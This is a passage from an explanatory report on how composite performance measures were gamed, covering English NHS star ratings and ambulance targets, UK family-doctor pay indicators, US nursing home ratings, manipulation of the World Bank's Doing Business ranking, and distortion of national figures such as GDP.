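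His model also leaves out real improvement, since borrowers can only distort their figures. In a school or hospital, giving less weight to a component that staff can manipulate also reduces the reward for improving it honestly.

### What a composite hides from researchers

The official who took A to 100 reported a score of 67.8. A colleague who really improved all three services by 17.8 points would report the same score. A researcher who used only the composite to study whether a reform had worked would treat the two officials as equally successful.

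Composites can mislead researchers even when nobody games them. A regression estimates how several factors relate to an outcome, and researchers sometimes include a composite to stand in for something they can't measure, such as health. Millimet and Paloyo (2026) proved in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* that no weighted sum can guarantee that all the estimated effects will approach their true values as the amount of data grows.

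Suppose a researcher wants to know how unemployment affects voting, and includes a health index to control for differences in health between districts. If the index omits mental health, and mental health is worse where unemployment is high, the estimated effect of unemployment will wrongly include some of the effect of mental health, even if the researcher has measured unemployment perfectly. Millimet and Paloyo call this residual confounding, and show that the choice of index can even change whether an estimated effect is positive or negative. When they studied local health and the change in the Republican vote between the 2020 and 2024 American presidential elections, their conclusions often depended on which index they used.

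They urge researchers to state how the components relate to what they are supposed to measure. In a test of financial knowledge, the answers are signs of a single underlying ability, so one good question can replace another, and averaging them reduces error. In an index of household wealth, the components make up the wealth itself. Leaving out the value of the house changes what the index measures, whereas dropping one test question makes the score noisier. Most wellbeing indices are of this second kind, so the statistical case for averaging, which assumes many imperfect measurements of the same thing, applies to them only in part.

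## What happened when hospitals and care homes were rated on many measures at once?

Since 2001, governments have used scores made of many measures to judge English hospitals and ambulance services, British family doctors and American nursing homes. People gamed all three systems. Using many measures seems to have helped most in the family doctors' scheme, where recorded care at first improved on most of the rewarded measures. English ambulance services improved mainly on the few targets they could lose their rating for missing. American nursing homes gamed the parts of the score that they reported themselves.

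### How the English star ratings worked

From 2001 to 2005 the English government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other health services. Bevan and Hood report that each rating summarised about 50 kinds of target. A few were "key targets", mainly for waiting times, and the rest formed a "balanced scorecard".

Key targets mattered far more than the scorecard. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, list the penalties for ambulance trusts in 2004–05. A trust got two penalty points for narrowly missing a key target and six for missing it badly, and six points meant zero stars. One bad miss was therefore enough for a zero-star rating, however well the trust did on everything else. For the key targets, the rating worked rather like a composite that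 equals its lowest score.

Hospitals were not paid directly for their stars, but managers had good reason to fear a low rating. In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At another zero-star hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Trusts with three stars received public praise and more freedom from central control.

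### Did patients really wait less?

Reported waiting times fell sharply. In March 1998, about 185,000 patients in England had been waiting more than nine months for hospital admission. By March 2005, the figure was 41 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004.

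Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had health services similar to England's but no star ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland, to cancel out trends common to both countries. It estimated that the English policy cut the number of patients waiting more than six months by about 20%, and the number waiting more than a year by close to 60%. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the average wait fell by only 13 days. The results are compatible because most patients had never waited as long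 as six months.

Some of the improvement was false. Hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit for surgery or unable to attend, and time spent suspended did not count towards the target. Propper and colleagues found evidence that hospitals used suspensions and removals from the waiting list to manipulate their figures. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. But hospitals also treated more non-emergency patients than before, which they could not have done just by relabelling the list. Auditors who made spot checks at 55 trusts concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trend.

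The figures for emergency departments are more doubtful. In 2004–05 trusts reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, about the same rise as in the official figures. The official figures probably overstated how good the service was, but the improvement was probably real.

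Hospitals also met the four-hour target in ways that helped patients little or harmed them. Doctors reported that managers drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. A separate target required hospitals to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

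The worst documented harm was in Bristol, where an eye service met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Propper and colleagues found no general decline in emergency care or in the quality of hospital treatment, but serious harm at one clinic may not show up in national averages. Patients could not have used the star ratings to spot the danger either. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

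### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

Ambulance trusts joined the star ratings in 2002. Staff sorted emergency calls into category A, for possible immediate threats to life, and the less urgent categories B and C. The hardest key target was to reach 75% of category A calls within eight minutes. The table uses figures from Bevan and Hamblin to show how many trusts met four standards, out of 32 trusts in the first year and 31 in the second.

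| Standard | Place in the rating | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

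Ambulance services did no better on the scorecard target than on the standard left out of the rating. For their managers, a broad composite had in practice become a test of one or two numbers. The contrast with Wales suggests that the rating had an effect. Wales had the same eight-minute target but no star ratings, and its ambulances reached only about half of category A calls in time from 2001 to 2004.

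Inspectors found that staff had altered some of the English response times. Normally the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer, but at some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. The inspectors used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, and most of the suspect trusts had recorded a number outside the expected range. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but only because its staff often rounded the times they entered by hand.

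About a third of trusts had "corrected" their times. The inspectors estimated that these corrections raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, compared with improvements of up to 20% since 1999. So most of the gain did not come from altered times, but trusts could cheat in other ways. They decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from less than 10% of emergency calls to more than 50%. If staff put a call in category A only when an ambulance was nearby, they could meet the target with accurate times.

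Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues did this or changed a call's category afterwards, though the inspectors found hard evidence in only one case. In 2006 a government audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed the category after the job was done. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Those faster responses were real, but rural patients would have waited longer.

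Exposure did not always stop ambulance services from altering response times. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders, but up to three years later its control room staff were still changing times by hand. They altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

### Paying family doctors on 146 indicators

In 2004 the NHS across the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which tied about a quarter of family doctors' income to a points score. The framework had 146 indicators, worth up to 1,050 points in total (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008, *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*). More than half of the points were for clinical care, and the rest were for things such as how the practice was organised and what patients thought of it. An average practice with four doctors could earn about £130,000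 a year from a full score.

Most points were added together, so a practice could make up for poor diabetes care with good asthma care. But 100 points depended on the practice's third-worst disease area. This gave doctors a reason to work on their weaker areas without letting one very bad result decide the whole bonus.

Most of the clinical indicators measured the percentage of patients for whom a practice met a target. For example, a practice earned up to 19 points for controlling the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. It earned nothing if it succeeded with 25% of them or fewer, and its points then rose steadily to the full 19 at 70%. Doctors could leave out patients for whom the target was unsuitable, such as those who were terminally ill or who had ignored three invitations to attend. This "exception reporting" protected patients from pointless or harmful treatment, but doctors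 could also use it to raise their income.

Suppose a practice has 100 patients with heart disease and has controlled the blood pressure of 63. Its result is 63%, which earns about 16 points. If it excludes ten of the other 37 patients, its result becomes 63 out of 90, or 70%, and it earns all 19 points without treating anyone else.

Gravelle and colleagues looked for this at 916 Scottish practices. Only practices below the upper limit could gain by excluding more patients, and they could gain more after the payment for each point rose by 75% in the second year. Practices that had been below the limit in the first year excluded 8.55% of patients in the second, compared with an estimated 7.25% without the incentive. The paper's abstract estimates improper exclusions at 0.87% of patients, which is less than this difference of 1.3 percentage points. On either estimate, most exclusions at these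 practices were probably legitimate.

Doctors as a group also did more than the scheme paid for. About 91% of practices reported results above the upper limits and could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing money. Gravelle and colleagues take this as a sign of altruism. It may also mean that the limits were too low to separate good practices from average ones.

*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, reports that the excluded patients were slightly more likely to be older, poorer and ill with several conditions, and that they were more likely to die in the following year. Doctors were supposed to exclude the terminally ill, so the higher death rate is not in itself evidence of neglect. But the exclusions make a practice's score least informative about some of the patients who most need care.

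### Did the family doctors' scheme improve care?

In the most thorough review of the evidence, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, compared recorded care with what earlier trends would have predicted. This matters because care had been improving before the scheme began. The table shows the median difference in percentage points:

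| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, after payments began | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never rewarded, over the same period | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Previously rewarded, after payments ended | −10.7 | −12.8 |

After one year, 74 of the 83 rewarded indicators were above trend, so doctors had not just concentrated on a few easy ones. The gains were largest where performance had been worst. This is what one would hope for from a broad scheme, though nobody ran a narrow one for comparison. After three years, only 40 of the 72 indicators that researchers could still assess were above trend.

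Unrewarded care got slightly worse, most clearly in simple tasks such as taking a measurement, which fell 4.3 points below trend after three years. Unrewarded treatments hardly changed. This fits the economists' prediction that people neglect what isn't rewarded, but the effect was small and the review had only 19 indicators of unrewarded care.

Scotland abolished the payments in 2016 and England kept them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (2023) found that three years later, recorded care in Scotland had fallen relative to England on 10 of 16 indicators. Blood pressure control was down by 10 to 20 points. There was no significant difference on the treatment indicators.

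Scottish doctors may have done less of the work once nobody paid them for it, or they may have kept doing much of it but recorded it less carefully. A prescription leaves a record whether or not anyone pays the doctor to keep one, so the stability of the treatment indicators suggests that at least part of the fall came from poorer recording. Part of the early improvement may likewise have come from better recording.

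Having many measures also did not ensure that the scheme's priorities were sensible. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for clinical indicators with estimates of the lives and healthy years each treatment could save, and found no relationship.

### American nursing homes and the parts they report themselves

Since 2008 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. Independent inspectors' findings determine a home's initial number of stars. The agency then adds or subtracts stars for staffing and for measures of residents' health. In the system's early years, homes reported both of these themselves.

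A good rating was valuable. According to an analysis by Werner and colleagues, cited by the American think tank Brookings (2016), the market share of one-star homes fell by 8% after the ratings came out, and that of five-star homes rose by more than 6%.

The inspection rating was the hardest part to improve. Only the top 10% of homes in each state could receive five stars for inspections, so a home had to outperform others in its state as well as satisfy the inspectors. The self-reported parts were easier to improve. According to Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service*, a home with an average inspection result of three stars could gain two more from its own figures and advertise itself as a five-star home. Like the official who relabelled records in the earlier example, homes put their effort into the component that was easiest to alter.

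In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) studied 1,219 nursing homes in California using ratings from 2009 to 2013, financial records and patients' complaints. They found little correlation between a home's self-reported results and its inspection results, either at the same time or later, according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*. This raises the suspicion of gaming but doesn't prove it, because a home can have plenty of nurses and still fail an inspection because of its kitchen.

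The researchers therefore built a stricter test, which NIHCM's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017) summarises. They built a statistical model from homes that showed no sign of inflating their figures, then used it to predict the highest rating each of the other homes could plausibly have earned. They classed any home above its predicted maximum as a likely cheat. By this test, between 6% and 8.5% of homes had inflated their ratings. The test would wrongly flag a home whose unusually good care the model failed to predict, and would miss one that exaggerated only slightly.

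This composite included inspection results that could be used to check the homes' claims about themselves. But the formula added the two together, so high self-reported scores could make up for a mediocre inspection. The agency could have used a large gap between them as a reason to investigate.

In 2018 the agency began to calculate staffing ratings from payroll records. These records are harder to falsify than a home's own summary of its staffing, because auditors can compare them with the wages the home paid. Fordham University's *Xu Han, PhD, Assistant Professor of Information, Technology, and Operations* credits Han's research with prompting the agency to improve the accuracy of self-reported data, but the university has an interest in promoting its own professor's work. The payroll rule did not end self-reporting in the health measures, many of which still came from the homes' own assessments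 of their residents.

### Problems that honest reporting would not solve

Composite health scores can mislead patients even when every figure in them is correct. Medicare also gives hospitals star ratings, and in 2015 about 87% of specialist hospitals received four or five stars, compared with 28% of all hospitals. The specialist hospitals may have been better, but they also reported fewer measures, and the formula averaged only the measures each hospital reported. Hospitals that reported on more areas of care tended to score worse. A formula like this can give a hospital a reason not to collect data that might make it look bad.

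Chance also strongly influences ratings. Simulations suggest that about 30% of American hospitals would change their star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. Fixed cut-offs add to the problem by magnifying small differences. In an English rating of stroke care, a hospital whose typical patient waited just under 30 minutes for a clot-dissolving drug scored 100, while one whose typical patient waited a few seconds longer scored 90.

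The choice of weights can be just as arbitrary. One American index of patient safety originally gave bedsores 21 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because its weights reflected only how common each problem was, not how much harm it did. Few hospitals are good at everything, so changing the weights can move a hospital almost anywhere in a ranking.

*Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, a review from August 2026, reports that the Health Foundation, an English charity, advised against developing composite scores for family doctors. The foundation thought letting people choose the indicators they care about from a menu might be better. The review adds that a dashboard could make the measures easier to understand, both separately and together.

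A menu of indicators would avoid arbitrary weights, but it might also do less to improve care. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a report ranking 24 hospitals on safety, gave a second group of hospitals a private report and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve. They did not lose patients to their rivals, and their managers had not expected them to. Those with poor results acted because they worried about their reputations, and a simple public ranking threatens a hospital's reputation far more than a menu of indicators does.

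## How was the World Bank's Doing Business ranking manipulated?

This report includes the World Bank's Doing Business index, which measured business regulation rather than wellbeing, because its manipulation is unusually well documented. In October 2017, Bank staff changed three data points about China, which raised its rank from 85th to 78th. A law firm later reconstructed the changes almost day by day. Governments had already been gaming the index from outside for years, mostly by legal means.

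### How the index worked

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, published its first Doing Business report in 2003 and added a full ranking in 2006. The Bank's guide to the method lists ten topics in the last edition's index: starting a business, construction permits, electricity connections, registering property, credit, protecting minority investors, taxes, foreign trade, enforcing contracts and insolvency. The Bank scored 190 economies on every topic and ranked each by the plain average of its scores. Qatar scored 99.4 for paying taxes and 28.0 for protecting minority investors, but a middling 68.7 overall.

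To make countries comparable, the Bank asked local lawyers, accountants, officials and other experts about a hypothetical firm that knew and obeyed every rule. The firm was in the country's largest business city, or in each of the two largest if the population exceeded 100 million. *Doing Business*, a review by outside economists (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), notes that the experts described the law as written even where firms often ignored it.

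The Bank ranked countries to put pressure on them. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 staff report that compared the ranking to sport: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

### How governments climbed the ranking

The ranking gave political leaders something simple to promise. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, aimed first for 50th place and later for 30th. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms.

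Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees rose 11 places on average, and those without fell 13. The first group carried out more reforms, but Doshi and colleagues found that it also rose further per reform, by about 1.03 places compared with 0.55. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the committees chose reforms partly for their effect on the ranking. A government that sets up a committee may also be better at carrying out its reforms.

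India explicitly tied its reforms to the index. About a month after Modi announced his campaign, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of them and cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one. Officials also lobbied the Doing Business team for a better score. Modi's government created a similar ranking of India's states, and in one edition his party governed seven of the top ten. Doshi and colleagues suggest that these states may have cooperated more, or that the government may have been rewarding its allies.

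Quicker registration helps anyone registering a business. It is gaming only if the government neglects something more important because the index doesn't cover it. Alfaro and colleagues report that some countries changed minor technicalities that could raise their rank with little effort, while others resisted sound advice from the Bank's own experts because it conflicted with the index. In extreme cases, governments pressed the Bank's staff or the local experts to change the scores.

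Governments cared about their rank partly because they thought investors did. To test whether investors did care, Doshi and colleagues described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals, using real figures for India's growth, inflation, unemployment and income. They told some that its Doing Business rank was 30, told others it was 130, and gave the rest no rank. On a seven-point scale, investors who saw the rank of 30 were about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130. But they were not significantly more willing than those who saw no rank, so the difference came mainly from the bad rank putting investors off.

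Real investors know far more about a country than this, so the experiment doesn't show that the ranking affected actual investment. In a second experiment, on voters' likely reactions, members of the Indian public attached more importance to India's rank when they heard that China's was high.

### Laws on paper and firms in practice

The experts described the law, so a government could raise its score by changing a rule that few firms followed. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, found that the index hardly matched the Bank's surveys of real firms. *Doing business in a deals world* (2022), which builds on their work, gives the example of construction permits in India in 2014. A firm that followed the law would have needed about 180 days to get a permit, but firms that had obtained one reported an average of 33 days, with answers ranging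 from one day to 365.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argue that firms in weak states with strict rules make deals with officials, for instance through bribes or connections. If India had halved the legal time for permits to 90 days, its score would have improved, but a firm that already got its permits in a month might have noticed no difference. An earlier version of their research, *How Business Is Done and the ‘Doing Business’ Indicators*, found that when a country's official times fell, the times firms reported were as likely to rise as to fall.

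*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, reached similar results. The correlation between the index and firms' experience was 0.23 for the time to get a construction permit and only 0.10 for an electricity connection. Yet the overall score correlated at 0.77 with business managers' opinions of how burdensome their country's regulations were. So the index was a reasonable guide to which countries had heavy regulation, but a poor guide to particular procedures.

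The experts and the firms were answering different questions, so their answers would have differed even if no government had tried to climb the ranking. The mismatch alone is therefore not evidence of gaming, but it gave governments plenty of room to improve their scores without helping firms.

### India's 30-place jump

In October 2017 the Bank announced that India had jumped from 130th place to 100th. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, suspected that changes in the Bank's method explained much of the rise. They recalculated the ranking using only the original indicators and a fixed set of countries. Sandefur said in a BloombergQuint interview carried by The Quint that India would have moved from about 119th to 114th in the recalculated ranking.

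One objection was that this left out useful new indicators, so they tried again with all the indicators, joining the old and new series wherever the method had changed. For example, India's credit score for 2014 was 81.25 by the old method and 65 by the new one, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 1.25. With these adjustments, most of the jump disappeared again.

In the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business*, senior economist Shanta Devarajan replied that the Bank had changed its method deliberately and after wide consultation, that any rank depends on how other countries perform, and that India had carried out eight reforms in a year, which only two other countries matched. Sandefur accepted all three points in his Center for Global Development rejoinder, but said they did not make the two ranks comparable. He also found that seven of the 30 places India gained came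 from a revision to its score for the earlier year. The Bank first scored India at 55.27, which put it 130th. It later raised the score to 56.05, which would have put India 123rd, but still announced a rise from 130th.

The changes in method happened to favour India, whose government had not gamed the ranking in this case. They seemed to lower Chile's rank under a socialist president. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, suggested in January 2018 that this was political, then withdrew the remark and resigned. Sandefur saw no direct evidence of malicious intent.

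### How staff raised China's rank

Evidence of deliberate manipulation came later. In 2020 the Bank acknowledged irregularities in two editions of the report, and in January 2021 it hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how they had happened. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

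In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and it expected China to play a key role. Chinese officials had complained for months that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. (The investigators do not accuse them of misconduct.) The new edition was going to rank China 85th because, although China's score had risen, countries close to it in the ranking had improved more.

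A leader of the Doing Business team approved that version for printing on 16 October. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team to work out where China would rank if its data included Hong Kong, which the draft ranked separately at 5th. China would have ranked 70th. According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, then took charge and ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons.

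A member of the team also suggested using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores for China, instead of averaging the two as the Bank normally did. The team dropped the idea because the same rule would have raised the scores of other large countries too.

A small group of team leaders could not find a suitable change in method, so they looked for data they could change. They wanted data points that were open to some "reasonable question" and that they could alter with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. A Chinese law on loans backed by collateral met both conditions. Experts disagreed about its effect, so the team could defend giving China more credit for it, and no other country had the same law, so no other score had to change. The group also altered data on starting a business and paying taxes. The changes raised China's overall score by nearly a point and put it back in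 78th place.

Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was then advising Georgieva, wrote back "Excellent work" and told the team to publish. He later said that he did not remember the email and had played no part in revising the report, but the investigators did not believe him. They also report that Georgieva thanked a senior manager for doing his "bit for multilateralism" and went to another manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report. They found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes.

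The staff knew the changes were wrong but thought they would risk their jobs by refusing an order from senior leaders. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States.

### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

Two years later, the Doing Business team manipulated its list of the countries that had improved most. A draft for the 2020 edition put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the Bank's research arm, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. One employee went to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct. The team instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its laws on debt and reducing the estimated time firms needed to comply with a new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team had to change its figure as well.

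When the Bank corrected the data, Saudi Arabia slipped only from 62nd to 63rd, according to GKToday's *World Bank's updated Doing Business rankings*, but it lost the valuable title of top improver. Saudi Arabia had paid the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that Doing Business measured, and Djankov had publicly predicted that the advice would improve its results. He told the investigators that two senior officials responsible for the region came up with the idea of changing the data. Both denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place.

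The Bank sold advice to some of the countries it ranked. In *The demise of Doing Business*, Beck (2021) points to a deeper conflict of interest: member governments own the Bank, so it would still have been ranking its owners even if it had stopped selling advice.

In Azerbaijan's case, the changes lowered the score. Djankov suspected that the government was influencing the local experts. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he told them to withhold credit on three topics anyway. This lowered Azerbaijan's score by almost two points and took it off the list of top improvers. He also brought forward a change to the minority investors topic after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score further. Djankov maintained that both decisions made the report more accurate. The Bank had no written rule against either, which made it hard to distinguish honest correction from manipulation.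 When the Bank later restored the data, Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that the country would have been among the ten biggest improvers.

The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021 and later launched a successor, Business Ready. Georgieva was by then head of the International Monetary Fund. In a statement quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. In October 2021, the IMF's executive board found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in office. It gave her a second term in 2024.

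### Did having ten topics help the manipulators?

The China case seems to show that an index with many components gives manipulators more chances to find a data point they can use. Suppose that one data point in 20 is suitable because it is both open to dispute and unique to its country. The chance that an index contains at least one suitable data point is 5% if it has only one data point and 87% if it has 40.

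The manipulation was probably also harder to notice because many countries did well on some topics and badly on others. The average correlation between any two topics was only 0.50, so a few extra points on one would not have looked strange.

Each component of an index counts for less when there are more of them. Swarajya reports that the World Bank's correction lowered China's score from 65.3 to 64.6. Because the overall score was an average of ten topics, staff had to add about seven points in total across the three topics they changed to raise it by 0.7, whereas an index with a single topic would have required only 0.7 points.

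Such a small rise was worth manipulating the data for only because the Bank turned scores into ranks. Many countries had similar scores, so 0.7 points moved China seven places. In Sandefur's figures for India, a revision of 0.78 points also moved it seven places. Had the Bank published only scores, few politicians would have boasted about China's rise from 64.6 to 65.3.

People who can edit an index's data can falsify it even if it has only one component. The extra components in Doing Business mainly let the staff choose the changes that were easiest to defend. The need to treat similar countries alike limited what they could do. The two-cities method failed because it would have helped China's rivals, and the change to Saudi Arabia's tax data spilled over to the Emirates. The case is consistent with the idea that more components give manipulators more places to look for useful changes, but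 it cannot show that a narrower ranking would have been safer, because the same people would have controlled its data.

### Did the ranking lead to useful reforms?

The best defence of the ranking is that it got governments to act. The Independent Evaluation Group counted 2,960 reforms in 184 economies between the 2010 and 2020 editions. It found that the index led governments to work with the Bank on regulation far more often than the Bank's assessments based on firm surveys did. Some agencies that governments set up to climb the ranking later moved on to reforms it did not cover. Indonesia, for instance, changed more than 70 laws.

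Some of these reforms would probably have happened anyway. Doshi and colleagues tested whether countries were faster to make starting a business easier after the full ranking appeared in 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, they found modest extra reductions in the number of procedures and the cost, but no clear effect on the number of days or the minimum capital required. However, the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually before 2006, so a sudden break would have been hard to detect.

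The Independent Evaluation Group found good evidence that cheaper registration encourages people to start or register firms and that easier customs procedures increase trade, but no rigorous evidence of benefits from the measured reforms to construction permits or electricity connections.

The index also missed some successful reforms. Of 38 country strategies that included work on Doing Business topics, 74% achieved or mostly achieved their aims in that area, but only 45% also showed improved indicators. A government could therefore get no credit for a useful reform, which gave it another reason to prefer reforms that the Bank would count.

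The evaluators also studied countries in detail. Six of those that rose in the ranking had little to show for it:

| Country | Rank in 2010 edition | Rank in 2020 edition | What the evaluators reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 128 | 53 | Economic growth and job growth slowed |
| India | 133 | 63 | Business groups and foreign investors did not feel the benefits |
| Russia | 120 | 28 | Some obstacles reported in business surveys got worse |
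| China | 89 | 31 | Analysts could not measure the economic effect |
| Jordan | 100 | 75 | Direct economic benefits were hard to identify |
| Rwanda | 67 | 38 | The country missed its goal of becoming a middle-income country |

These cases don't prove that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how the countries would have done without them. Jordan, for example, faced regional shocks. But when the evaluators compared many countries, many of the correlations between changes in the indicators and growth, employment or investment disappeared once they allowed for other factors.

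A 2023 study in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*, reported by African Business, found that higher Doing Business scores did not raise GDP and were associated with lower GDP in the short run. The researchers suggest that governments may have focused on what the ranking measured and neglected more important reforms. That is plausible, but governments may also have tried harder to climb the ranking when their economies were already in trouble.

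Rwanda's record on credit shows how much a score could differ from what firms experienced. The country ranked fourth in the world for getting credit after the Bank counted seven reforms there. In a 2019 survey, only 12% of Rwandan firms said they had bank financing for investment, and more firms named access to finance as their main obstacle than named any other.

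## Have national wellbeing indices been gamed?

Governments have distorted some of the figures that go into national wellbeing indices, including economic growth and school enrolment. It is much harder to find a case of someone gaming a whole wellbeing index the way World Bank staff gamed Doing Business, probably because most of these indices have little effect on anyone's job or budget. There is more reason to suspect gaming in the composite indices that governments use to judge local officials. The United Nations is now discussing whether broader measures of progress should influence development finance.

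### Indices with little at stake

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index has 33 indicators in nine areas, including health, education, use of time and psychological wellbeing. Interviewers survey thousands of people, and the index counts how many thresholds each person reaches, much as the UN's poverty index does. The government draws on the framework in its planning but is not known to use the index to decide officials' pay or promotion.

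The UK publishes 59 measures of national wellbeing each year and seven headline measures each quarter, but doesn't combine them into a score, so ministers have no single number to promote. *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), the Office for National Statistics' September 2026 bulletin, reports that gross domestic product (GDP) per head had risen, but more young people were out of work and education, people rated their health worse, and only about one in four trusted the government. If the government had been manipulating these figures, it would probably have started with the one for trust.

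The World Happiness Report ranks countries, so it gives governments more to boast about. Its ranking uses the average answer to one question, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (worst possible life) to 10 (best possible life). Many readers mistake the ranking for a composite because the report also discusses factors, such as income and life expectancy, that help to explain the results. The polling company Gallup asks the question, typically of about 1,000 people per country each year. A government can't raise its score by editing its own records, though people in a police state may give a stranger cautious answers.

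None of the three has had a known scandal like the one at Doing Business. This is only weak evidence that they have not been gamed, because the full story of Doing Business did not come out until a law firm had read the Bank's internal documents, and nobody seems to have investigated these indices in a comparable way. Researchers have studied individual figures much more closely, especially those that governments produce about themselves.

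### Economic growth and night lights

National income is a component of the Human Development Index (HDI) and many similar indices, and governments usually calculate it themselves. Some have put great pressure on their statisticians. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of work by the economist Luis Martinez, reports that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory.

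Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images of lights at night to audit reported GDP. Places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office cannot edit the images. The same growth in lights went with a larger rise in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a country that grew by 4% would typically report 5.4%.

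Growth in autocracies might simply produce less light, which would explain the difference without any exaggeration. But the pattern remained after Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, including economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of their statistics offices. The timing is stronger evidence of exaggeration, because an earlier version of his paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), reports that the gap widened when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections.

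The exaggeration also appeared where outsiders could not check it. In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez said that autocracies avoided inflating their trade figures, which other countries can verify, and instead inflated public investment and government consumption. American nursing homes likewise did suspiciously well on the parts of their rating that they reported themselves. The 35% estimate is an average, however, and does not show that any particular government lied.

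### The dispute over infant deaths in Cuba

Cuba is a poor country that reports very low infant mortality (deaths in the first year of life per 1,000 live births). OnCubaNews' *Why Has Infant Mortality Increased in Cuba?* gives official rates of 38.7 in 1970, 7.9 in 1996 and 4.0 in 2018, and calls the rate one of the health ministry's most important indicators. Admirers of Cuban health care often cite the low rate.

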